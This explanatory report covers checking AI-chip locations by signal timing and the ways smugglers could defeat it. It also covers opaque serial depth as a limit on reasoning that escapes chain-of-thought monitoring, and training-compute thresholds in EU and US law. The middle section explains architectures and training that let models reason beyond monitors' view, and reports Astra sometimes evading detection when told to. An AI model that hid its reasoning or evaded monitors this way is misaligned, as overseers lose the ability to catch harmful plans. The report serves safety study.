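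In 2007, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch at the University of Cambridge demonstrated a relay attack on chip-and-PIN payment cards, in which a terminal accepted a genuine card that was somewhere else. They also built a prototype defence using distance bounding, which requires precise timing at short range. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if a terminal allows a card even one spare millisecond to respond, the card could be up to 150 kilometres away.

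Makers of phones and cars have since adopted ultra-wideband radio, which uses pulses short enough to measure distances to within tens of centimetres. In *Ghost Peak* (2022), Patrick Leu and colleagues made commercial ultra-wideband chips report a distance of zero when the true distance was 12 metres. Up to 4 per cent of their attempts succeeded. The receiver had misjudged the signal's arrival time, though nothing had travelled faster than light. The designers had assumed that a receiver could reliably pick out the first genuine signal to arrive.

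Errors of a few nanoseconds hardly matter over hundreds of kilometres, and a plain relay makes a distant chip look further away, not nearer. But it is still possible to repeat the carmakers' other mistake with AI chips, which was to take a correct answer as proof that a particular object was present.

### Landmark servers

The most detailed public design for locating AI chips is in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. An ordinary server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge to the chip. The chip answers using its own secret key, and the landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals often fail to get through data centre walls, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

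In IAPS's example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Real measurements between data centres in the two cities give a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. It does not rule out North Korea, but a chip there could hardly reply that quickly because the country's connections are poor. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the distance limit to 4,848 kilometres. That limit no longer rules out China, so somebody should investigate.

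That example works only if signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. The table gives the shortest possible round trip between three pairs of cities, assuming a straight link and an instant reply.

| Cities | Distance | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.67 ms |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
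| Osaka and Shanghai | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms |

The chip that was really in Tokyo took 9.33 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip in Shanghai could not match that through fibre, but it could with a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, with a fraction of a millisecond to spare. A regulator who relied on this physical limit would therefore have to treat the Tokyo chip as possibly being in Shanghai. IAPS tested this stricter rule on real measurements and found that it might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

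A regulator could also draw a smaller circle based on the typical speed of internet traffic, which is slowed by detours and queues. The rule would then depend on the chip's owner having no private line much faster than the public internet. IAPS points out that most of the literature makes this assumption without stating it, and that anyone who can lease a private fibre can violate it.

Because the owner can always delay a reply, a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, though a fast one proves that something is near. Even without cheating, delay is a poor guide to distance. Messages between Seoul and Shanghai take about as long on average as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. Methods that estimate a position by combining delays from several landmarks are affected most. In a 2010 study that IAPS cites, added delay moved the apparent position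 by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of going undetected. A sound rule therefore requires the owner to show that the chip is close to a landmark in a permitted country, not that it is far from Beijing, which a slow reply cannot prove.

The system would be cheap. IAPS expected several dozen landmarks to be enough and put the cost at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Later estimates are higher. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate under $1 million for the chips' internal software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the range to using 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. By comparison, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) mentions a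 single smuggled shipment worth more than $100 million.

A rudimentary version of this location check already works on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it was released in 2022. Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers rented from Google, so regulators might not have to build their own network.

### What a fast reply leaves open

If a landmark receives a correct reply to its challenge in 4 milliseconds, the speed of light guarantees that something able to answer the challenge was within 600 kilometres of the landmark's clock at that moment. Showing that a particular chip is in Japan requires further evidence.

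Checking a chip's location by timing its replies works only if the chip's key is inside the chip and nowhere else. A copied key could answer from a cheap computer near the landmark while the chip worked in another country. Brands and Chaum's protocol has a similar gap, which cryptographers call terrorist fraud. The distant responder gives her secret bits to an accomplice near the verifier, the accomplice answers the timed part, and the responder signs the exchange afterwards. This conspiracy is unlikely with a borrowed bank card, but the owner of an AI chip is the suspect, so only the chip's resistance to tampering prevents it.

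James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. That makes casual theft less of a concern, but researchers have already extracted attestation keys from other companies' processors, and anyone who could exploit a weakness in the signature method might not need the key.

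The landmark's delay reports must also be trustworthy, because whoever controls the landmark can report any delay. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks in the suspect's country are the most exposed, because the suspect's agents can reach them physically. A rule that requires chips to be near permitted places at least needs no landmarks in that country.

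Even a perfect check shows a chip's location only at the moment it runs. Avellar and Grunewald note that checks cannot begin until somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so they miss diversion during shipping and storage. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip stolen then would never respond from its expected location.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), Chinese AI companies have been trying to rent Nvidia computing capacity outside China. Chips rented this way would all pass a location check because they are outside China.

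Timing has an advantage over checking labels because a replica has no key and cannot answer a challenge. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing as highly effective and not invasive, and would use it for continuous screening, with video checks or visits when something looks wrong.

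The value of location verification depends on who is trying to evade it. IAPS expects even an imperfect system to deter companies that are afraid of being caught, and compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled spammers get past it. It expects states that don't mind being caught to face higher costs and occasional exposure. An imperfect system is reasonable for export controls, where each intercepted shipment helps. A safety case that assumed no chips were in a certain country would need much stronger evidence, because a single undetected chip there would make the assumption false.

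### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, combines communication delays with other data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the system, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) in the trade publication CRN.

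AI Frontiers cites an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of tens of thousands to a million. The owners of the chips that most interest investigators avoid the software. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

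The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that timed location checks are one of about four options, and that periodic on-site audits would also qualify. The act could therefore become law without leading to any timed location checks.

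The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing. Given the H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence, infeasibility is no longer a strong objection to measuring delays, but it is still a fair objection to any claim that the result is secure against a determined state.

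The act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. In November it was one of three chip bills senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three such bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders could release the text within days. One campaigner for the measures was less certain, telling Marketplace that there was up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of them would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

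### Published remedies

More landmark servers would help most, and regulators could install them now. If the Tokyo chip replied to a landmark in its own city within a millisecond, it would have to be within 150 kilometres of it, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The regulator could then use that hard limit without rejecting honest owners. However, she would need many more servers near sensitive borders, which would give attackers more servers to take over.

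IAPS proposes combining the landmarks with a central registry that records where each chip should be. A smuggler would then have to obtain chips registered close to their real destination, and a chip that stopped responding would stand out. The registry depends on administration and law, and neither physics nor software can replace it.

Chip fingerprints are meant to stop an attacker from copying a chip's key. Two chips from the same production line differ in tiny ways the manufacturer cannot control, and a circuit called a physical unclonable function turns these differences into a number. A chip can rebuild its key from that number whenever it starts, so a thief who opens it while it is switched off finds no stored key. Companies already sell these circuits to protect keys. However, the word "unclonable" overstates the security of some designs. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues trained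 software to predict the outputs of several designs, and in 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues made a physical copy of another. IAPS's design relies on ordinary stored keys.

Quantum position verification would not require a key. In 2009 Nishanth Chandran and colleagues proved that ordinary messages cannot verify a responder's position against several cheats working together if that position is the responder's only credential. The cheats stand between the landmarks and the claimed position, copy each challenge as it passes and send the copies to one another. Quantum states cannot be copied in this way. In a typical scheme, one landmark sends a single particle of light and another sends an instruction for measuring it, timed to reach the claimed position together. An honest responder measures the particle and immediately answers both landmarks. A cheat who intercepts the particle on one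 side does not yet have the instruction, which her partner has intercepted on the other side.

This is not a hard limit either. In 2011 Harry Buhrman and colleagues proved that attackers can break any such scheme if they share enough entanglement, a quantum link between distant particles. The known general attacks need impractically large amounts, but nobody has ruled out attacks that need less. The security therefore depends on an estimate of how much entanglement the attackers share.

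The technology has so far been demonstrated only in laboratories. Good optical fibre absorbs about half the light every 15 kilometres, so only about one particle of light in a million survives 300 kilometres. AI chips also cannot receive single particles of light. If somebody installed a receiver beside the chip, the test would locate the receiver rather than the chip.

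## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

A model's design limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it has to write something. Current models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which developers monitor for signs of misbehaviour. If working out a harmful plan took more consecutive steps than the model can do between one word and the next, some of the planning would have to appear in the text.

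Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety case. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, then shows that monitoring would detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning adds. The first part is an inability argument based on the limited number of consecutive reasoning steps the model can take without writing them down.

### Why long reasoning passes through the text

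Nearly all current language models are transformers. To produce a token, a transformer passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines the hidden state with information stored from earlier tokens and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

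The work within a layer can happen all at once, but the layers have to run in order. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain that if a model computes a result at layer 40, later tokens can use the stored result only from layer 41 upwards. In a chain of dependent steps inside the model, each step therefore has to happen at a higher layer than the last, and the chain ends at the top layer no matter how many tokens the model processes. A result can return to the bottom layer only through the token the model has just written.

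A token carries little information. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, or 2¹⁸, so a token holds at most 18 bits. The model's hidden state has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, about a thousand times as much. To continue a long calculation, the model has to fit its intermediate results into the text.

### Circuit depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure this limit, because designers can disagree about what a layer is. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, that each take one or two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding four numbers takes three additions but only a depth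 of two, because the first two additions can happen at the same time. Adding a thousand numbers takes a depth of ten.

The depth of a function f is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it:

depth(f) = min (longest path in C), over every circuit C that computes f

The circuits need a size limit because, without one, a shallow circuit could compute any function by looking up the answer in a huge table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind require the size to grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights.

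A model's *opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth of computation between one point that people can read, such as a token, and the next. A model that writes a million tokens may do a huge number of consecutive steps in total, but its opaque serial depth is only that of the deepest stretch between tokens.

The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, and the hidden units then replace any negative sum with zero.

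| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input per unit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs per unit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any correct circuit gives an upper limit on the depth, so the depth here is at most 9. An analyst who overlooks a shallower circuit overestimates how much hidden reasoning the network can do, which is a safe mistake. The same oversight is dangerous when estimating the depth a task requires.

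### The Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Google's Gemma 3 family, where T is the number of tokens the model is reading:

| Model | Layers | Upper limit on depth | At full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

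In the 27B model, 52 layers attend only to a short stretch of recent text. The other ten attend to all of it, and each adds up T numbers twice. Each sum takes log₂ T steps, which accounts for the 20 log₂ T. At the full 128,000 tokens, log₂ T is about 17, so the length of the text contributes only 340 steps, and doubling it would add 20 more. A longer prompt therefore lets the model do much more computation in parallel but adds very few consecutive steps.

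The team also released a program that does the calculation in seconds from a model's code. It overestimates the depth of the Gemma models by about 28 per cent, which is again an error on the cautious side. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such designs are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The comparison is loose because their example had 28 layers and the Gemma model they compared it with has 48.

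### Designs that raise or remove the limit

The limit is specific to this architecture, and others have higher limits or none. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of the hidden state, T the number of tokens and H the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
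| Continuous hidden reasoning | L × H × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory that people cannot read | no limit in terms of L, T or D |

A recurrent network passes its hidden state directly from one token to the next, so a chain of steps can run along the text as well as up the layers. In continuous hidden reasoning, which Meta's experimental COCONUT uses, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 such steps, its opaque serial depth would be about 11.7 million. A model with an unreadable memory can retrieve a stored result, work on it further and save it again, so one stored item can contain the result of work from any number of earlier sessions.

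Looped transformers are a milder case. They send each token through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, as Kahn (2026) explains in a *Fortune* article on the design of OpenAI's model Astra. This saves computing power. Depth rises with the number of loops, so looping a whole 60-layer model twice makes it about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. *How concerned should we be* (2026), a post about Astra on the forum LessWrong, describes a research model called Huginn that ran with up to 64 loops. An AI-written literature summary in the post lists only two loops for the largest looped model published by then. Large loop counts may therefore be uneconomical, though nobody has published a test at the scale of frontier models.

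Counting the loops per token can also underestimate the longest chain of hidden computation. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, points to a memory-saving option in the Huginn design. Suppose the model does ten loops per token but has room to store the results of only five, so the sixth loop's result overwrites the first's. The next token's first loop then reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop and builds on it. The hidden chain therefore grows with every token, even though each token still gets ten loops.

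### Which outputs count as readable

The depth calculation depends on which points people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, offer a rule. They count an output as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Developers first trained the model to imitate material that people understand, such as text, code or images, at that point in the computation.
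- The output consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that training. Hidden states, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens do not count.
- Nobody has since changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for another type of data.

They add that developers must not train the model by sending corrections backwards through the tokens, as they do through hidden layers. That would shape the tokens to be as useful as possible to the next step, whether or not people could understand them.

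An auditor can apply the rule before training starts, using only the design and the training plan. But the rule depends on where the tokens came from, not whether anyone can follow them, so reasoning that turns to gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because legibility is hard to measure and impossible to know in advance. A developer who uses their measure in a safety case therefore needs a separate test of whether people can understand the text.

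For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where d is the length of the hidden state and S the length of the text, with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. The number of layers matters most, since the logarithms barely change, and across open models Sheffield and colleagues found a strong correlation between depth and layer count.

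DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's measured depth is unusually high because it repeats a small balancing calculation many times in each layer, which adds 12,200 steps on one path. Each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition of depth. They take Kimi K3's extra depth more seriously because it comes from a partly recurrent way of handling earlier text.

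The absolute numbers also depend heavily on what counts as one step. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step, so a single step can include several operations. Both figures are valid upper limits under their own definitions. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counted in the same way.

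Depth has grown slowly in open models, rising roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. Sheffield and colleagues project that it will double every three to four years if current trends continue. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have mostly made models reason for longer by having them write more.

A design change could end this quickly. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary text but also feeds its final hidden state back to the bottom layer along with each token. In models with a billion weights, this gave about the same benefit as training on 1.5 times as much text, with almost no extra computation per token when the model is running. The models also tended to write shorter reasoning. These benefits make the design commercially attractive.

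Wang and colleagues write that the feedback does not change how depth grows, whereas Sheffield and colleagues class the design among the most worrying. Both are right, because Wang and colleagues count all paths through the computation, while Sheffield and colleagues count only those that bypass the written tokens. Suppose a model does 2,000 consecutive steps per token and writes 10,000 tokens. The whole computation is about 20 million steps deep with or without the feedback. Without the feedback, the longest path passes through every token, where people can read the intermediate results. The feedback adds an equally long path through the hidden states, which raises the opaque serial depth from 2,000 to about 20 million.

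### OpenAI's "factor of two"

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used a looped design. Several safety researchers objected. According to Kahn, many of them worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and extending it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the news story with a short public reply on X. TNW (2026), a technology news site, dates the reply to Wednesday, 2 September, and quotes his wish to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Baert links to the post, which contains his often-repeated statement that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Colleagues at OpenAI soon made similar statements. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

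The sentence leaves several questions unresolved as evidence for a safety case. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot calculate Astra's depth from the ratio. Baert points out that Pachocki did not specify whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. The difference would be great if Astra stored its loops in the way Huginn can. Nothing public shows that it does, and one commenter replied that if it did, OpenAI's statements would have been close to lies. The comparison with GPT-4, a model from 2023, may also leave out a more recent jump in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

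Even doubling a model's layers may matter. *How concerned should we be* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without written reasoning. On that estimate, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. *How concerned should we be* gives the exact number with little confidence and predicts that looping through the same layers would help less than adding new ones.

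Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies report the opaque serial depth of their models, including internal prototypes with near-frontier abilities. These reports would answer most of the questions about Pachocki's sentence if someone outside the company checked them.

### What a harmful plan needs

A known architecture sets a hard limit on how many hidden steps a model can take. Anyone can verify this limit by checking the circuit and counting its gates, and it holds for every prompt and every set of weights. But it depends on agreement about which outputs are readable, and on the developer running the architecture she describes.

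Nobody has shown that a harmful plan needs 12,000 consecutive steps, or any other number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 1987 work by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis on planning a series of actions with uncertain results. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no circuit of reasonable size can solve every such problem at a depth proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

This supports the general idea that planning can require consecutive steps, but it doesn't establish a lower limit for any real plan. The conjecture is unproved, and the result concerns the hardest instances, as with NP-hard problems. It is also asymptotic, so it describes how depth grows with problem size but ignores constant factors. For a problem of size 128,000, log₂ n is about 17. Gemma 3 27B can do nearly 700 times that many steps before it writes a token, so a developer cannot use the theorem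 to determine whether a particular plan would fit.

Estimates of how much depth should cause concern vary widely for the same reason. According to *How concerned should we be*, the safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed 100,000 consecutive operations as the point at which a model no longer relies mainly on text. By Roger's count, GPT-3 does about 400 operations per token, so it would have to loop 250 times to reach that threshold. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected and suggested a figure in the hundreds, apparently counting layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so Roger's threshold corresponds to about 24,000 layers. Both figures are judgements about when to worry, and neither comes from an analysis of what a harmful task requires.

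A plan might also take few steps because the model has already learned most of it. Training involves very many consecutive steps, and their results remain in the weights, much as a chess player remembers an opening instead of working it out at the board. Sheffield and colleagues accept that models can do some harmful things without much hidden reasoning. They also note that a shallow model could learn from a deep model's outputs and gain skills it could not have developed by itself. Yuntian Deng and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to stop writing out several steps and do them in one pass instead. Such training lets a model do more within the depth limit but does not raise the limit.

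When a model operates a computer, Sheffield and colleagues do not count the computer as part of the AI system, so a long calculation in a program adds nothing to the model's depth. But the model has to write the program, and people can read it. A developer who relies on this argument therefore has to monitor programs as well as reasoning.

### Whether the text means what it says

Even if a model has to write its plan down, a monitor can catch the plan only if the words carry their ordinary meaning. They probably do in most cases. Models learn to write by imitating people, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this gives the tokens roughly the meanings people give them. Researchers can test this by replacing a model's reasoning with a paraphrase. If the model then does just as well, it was probably relying on what the words mean. Sheffield and colleagues cite an experiment in which training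 another model on paraphrases of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning worked about as well as training it on the originals.

Training can weaken the link between words and meaning, though. Developers usually try to prevent this by rewarding or penalising only the final answer, not the reasoning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way to give safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. They proposed two remedies that kept the reasoning more useful for monitoring without reducing performance. Such training does not change the depth limit, so measuring the limit would not detect this change in the reasoning.

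Four days after the reply on X, Pachocki (2026) reported in the essay *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other programs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Another is that models are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The third, which bears directly on the requirement, is that models have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

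### What models solve without writing

Several people measured this improvement when Astra came out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports results without written reasoning on 37 sets of tasks, and 31 of those sets allow only a one-token answer. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. It was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers' best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

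That estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. A direct fit to the results gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers brought this down to 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether it would, and concluded only that Astra's horizon, if it has one, is probably above eight minutes.

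The results for particular tasks are more informative than the average. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the score without written reasoning rose from 1 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 55 per cent for Astra. On competition mathematics it rose from 39 to 77 per cent. But Astra solved only 31 per cent of the sudokus and 15 per cent of the KenKen puzzles, a similar game that adds arithmetic. People usually solve such puzzles by a long series of deductions, so the low scores fit the idea that a shallow model needs to write down its intermediate steps. The scores don't show how much planning a model can do without writing.

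Another experiment shows that ability can rise without extra depth. When the researchers added a list of 500 counting numbers to the prompt, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. In a standard transformer, extra prompt tokens give the model more room to work in parallel but almost no more consecutive steps.

Baert tested consecutive steps more directly, using long lists of simple sums in which each line uses earlier results. The model had to give the final value without writing anything else. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4. Baert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the answer by statistical shortcuts, and designed versions that rule out the most obvious ones. On these versions, Astra's lead over the other models shrank to about a factor of three.

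If Pachocki's statement is right, a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 did seven times as many steps on the original test. Some of that gain came from shortcuts, and the rest would have to come from better use of depth, which would mean GPT-4 was working well below its limit. Developers therefore cannot assume that hidden reasoning will stay as weak as it is today just because the architecture stays the same. They have to measure it again for each new model, and their tests may miss the skills that matter.

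OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a cautious version of the inability argument for Astra. It reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra sometimes escaped detection when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and infers that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". But the length of tasks that need little written reasoning is growing, from about three minutes of human work for GPT-5.5 to perhaps half an hour for Astra.

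## Training compute as a ceiling on capability

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a much cruder measure than serial depth. Each operation is a FLOP, and training with more of them generally produces a more capable model. This suggests an inability argument that a model trained with fewer than some number X of FLOP cannot be dangerous.

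The count itself is easy to estimate. For a transformer,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Nobody knows how to calculate the least training compute with which anyone could produce a dangerous model. Physics gives no reason to think this amount is large. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the lowest training-compute threshold now in law.

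### The thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

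The presumption can be wrong in both directions. The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains that a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and that the Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk on other criteria. The Commission also accepts, in its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or the software people build around them.

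The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The official text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and enforcement began six days after that date.

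California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes, and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Large developers must publish safety protocols from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states "large" now means annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a company with less revenue avoids the heaviest duties regardless of what its model can do.

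All three laws use training compute to decide which developers have to do more work. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. None of the laws treats a model below the threshold as proven safe. A developer who cites the same threshold in a safety case needs the much stronger claim that no model below it is dangerous, and has to find evidence for that elsewhere.

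Even as a filter, the training compute figure relies on honest reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November open letter to EU leaders that points out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check compute claims itself.

### Better algorithms and data

Six months after Llama 3.1 405B came out, DeepSeek released R1, which was much better at mathematics and science questions. It had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each one. By the formula above, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total and a third of the EU threshold. The later training that turned the model into R1 added comparatively little, so a rule based on that threshold would have flagged Llama but not the stronger R1.

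Researchers describe algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the main estimates, including a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues and a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives two more, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest. The ranges in the table are different kinds of interval, so they are only roughly comparable.

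| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

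The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish their training compute and because benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend. Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year.

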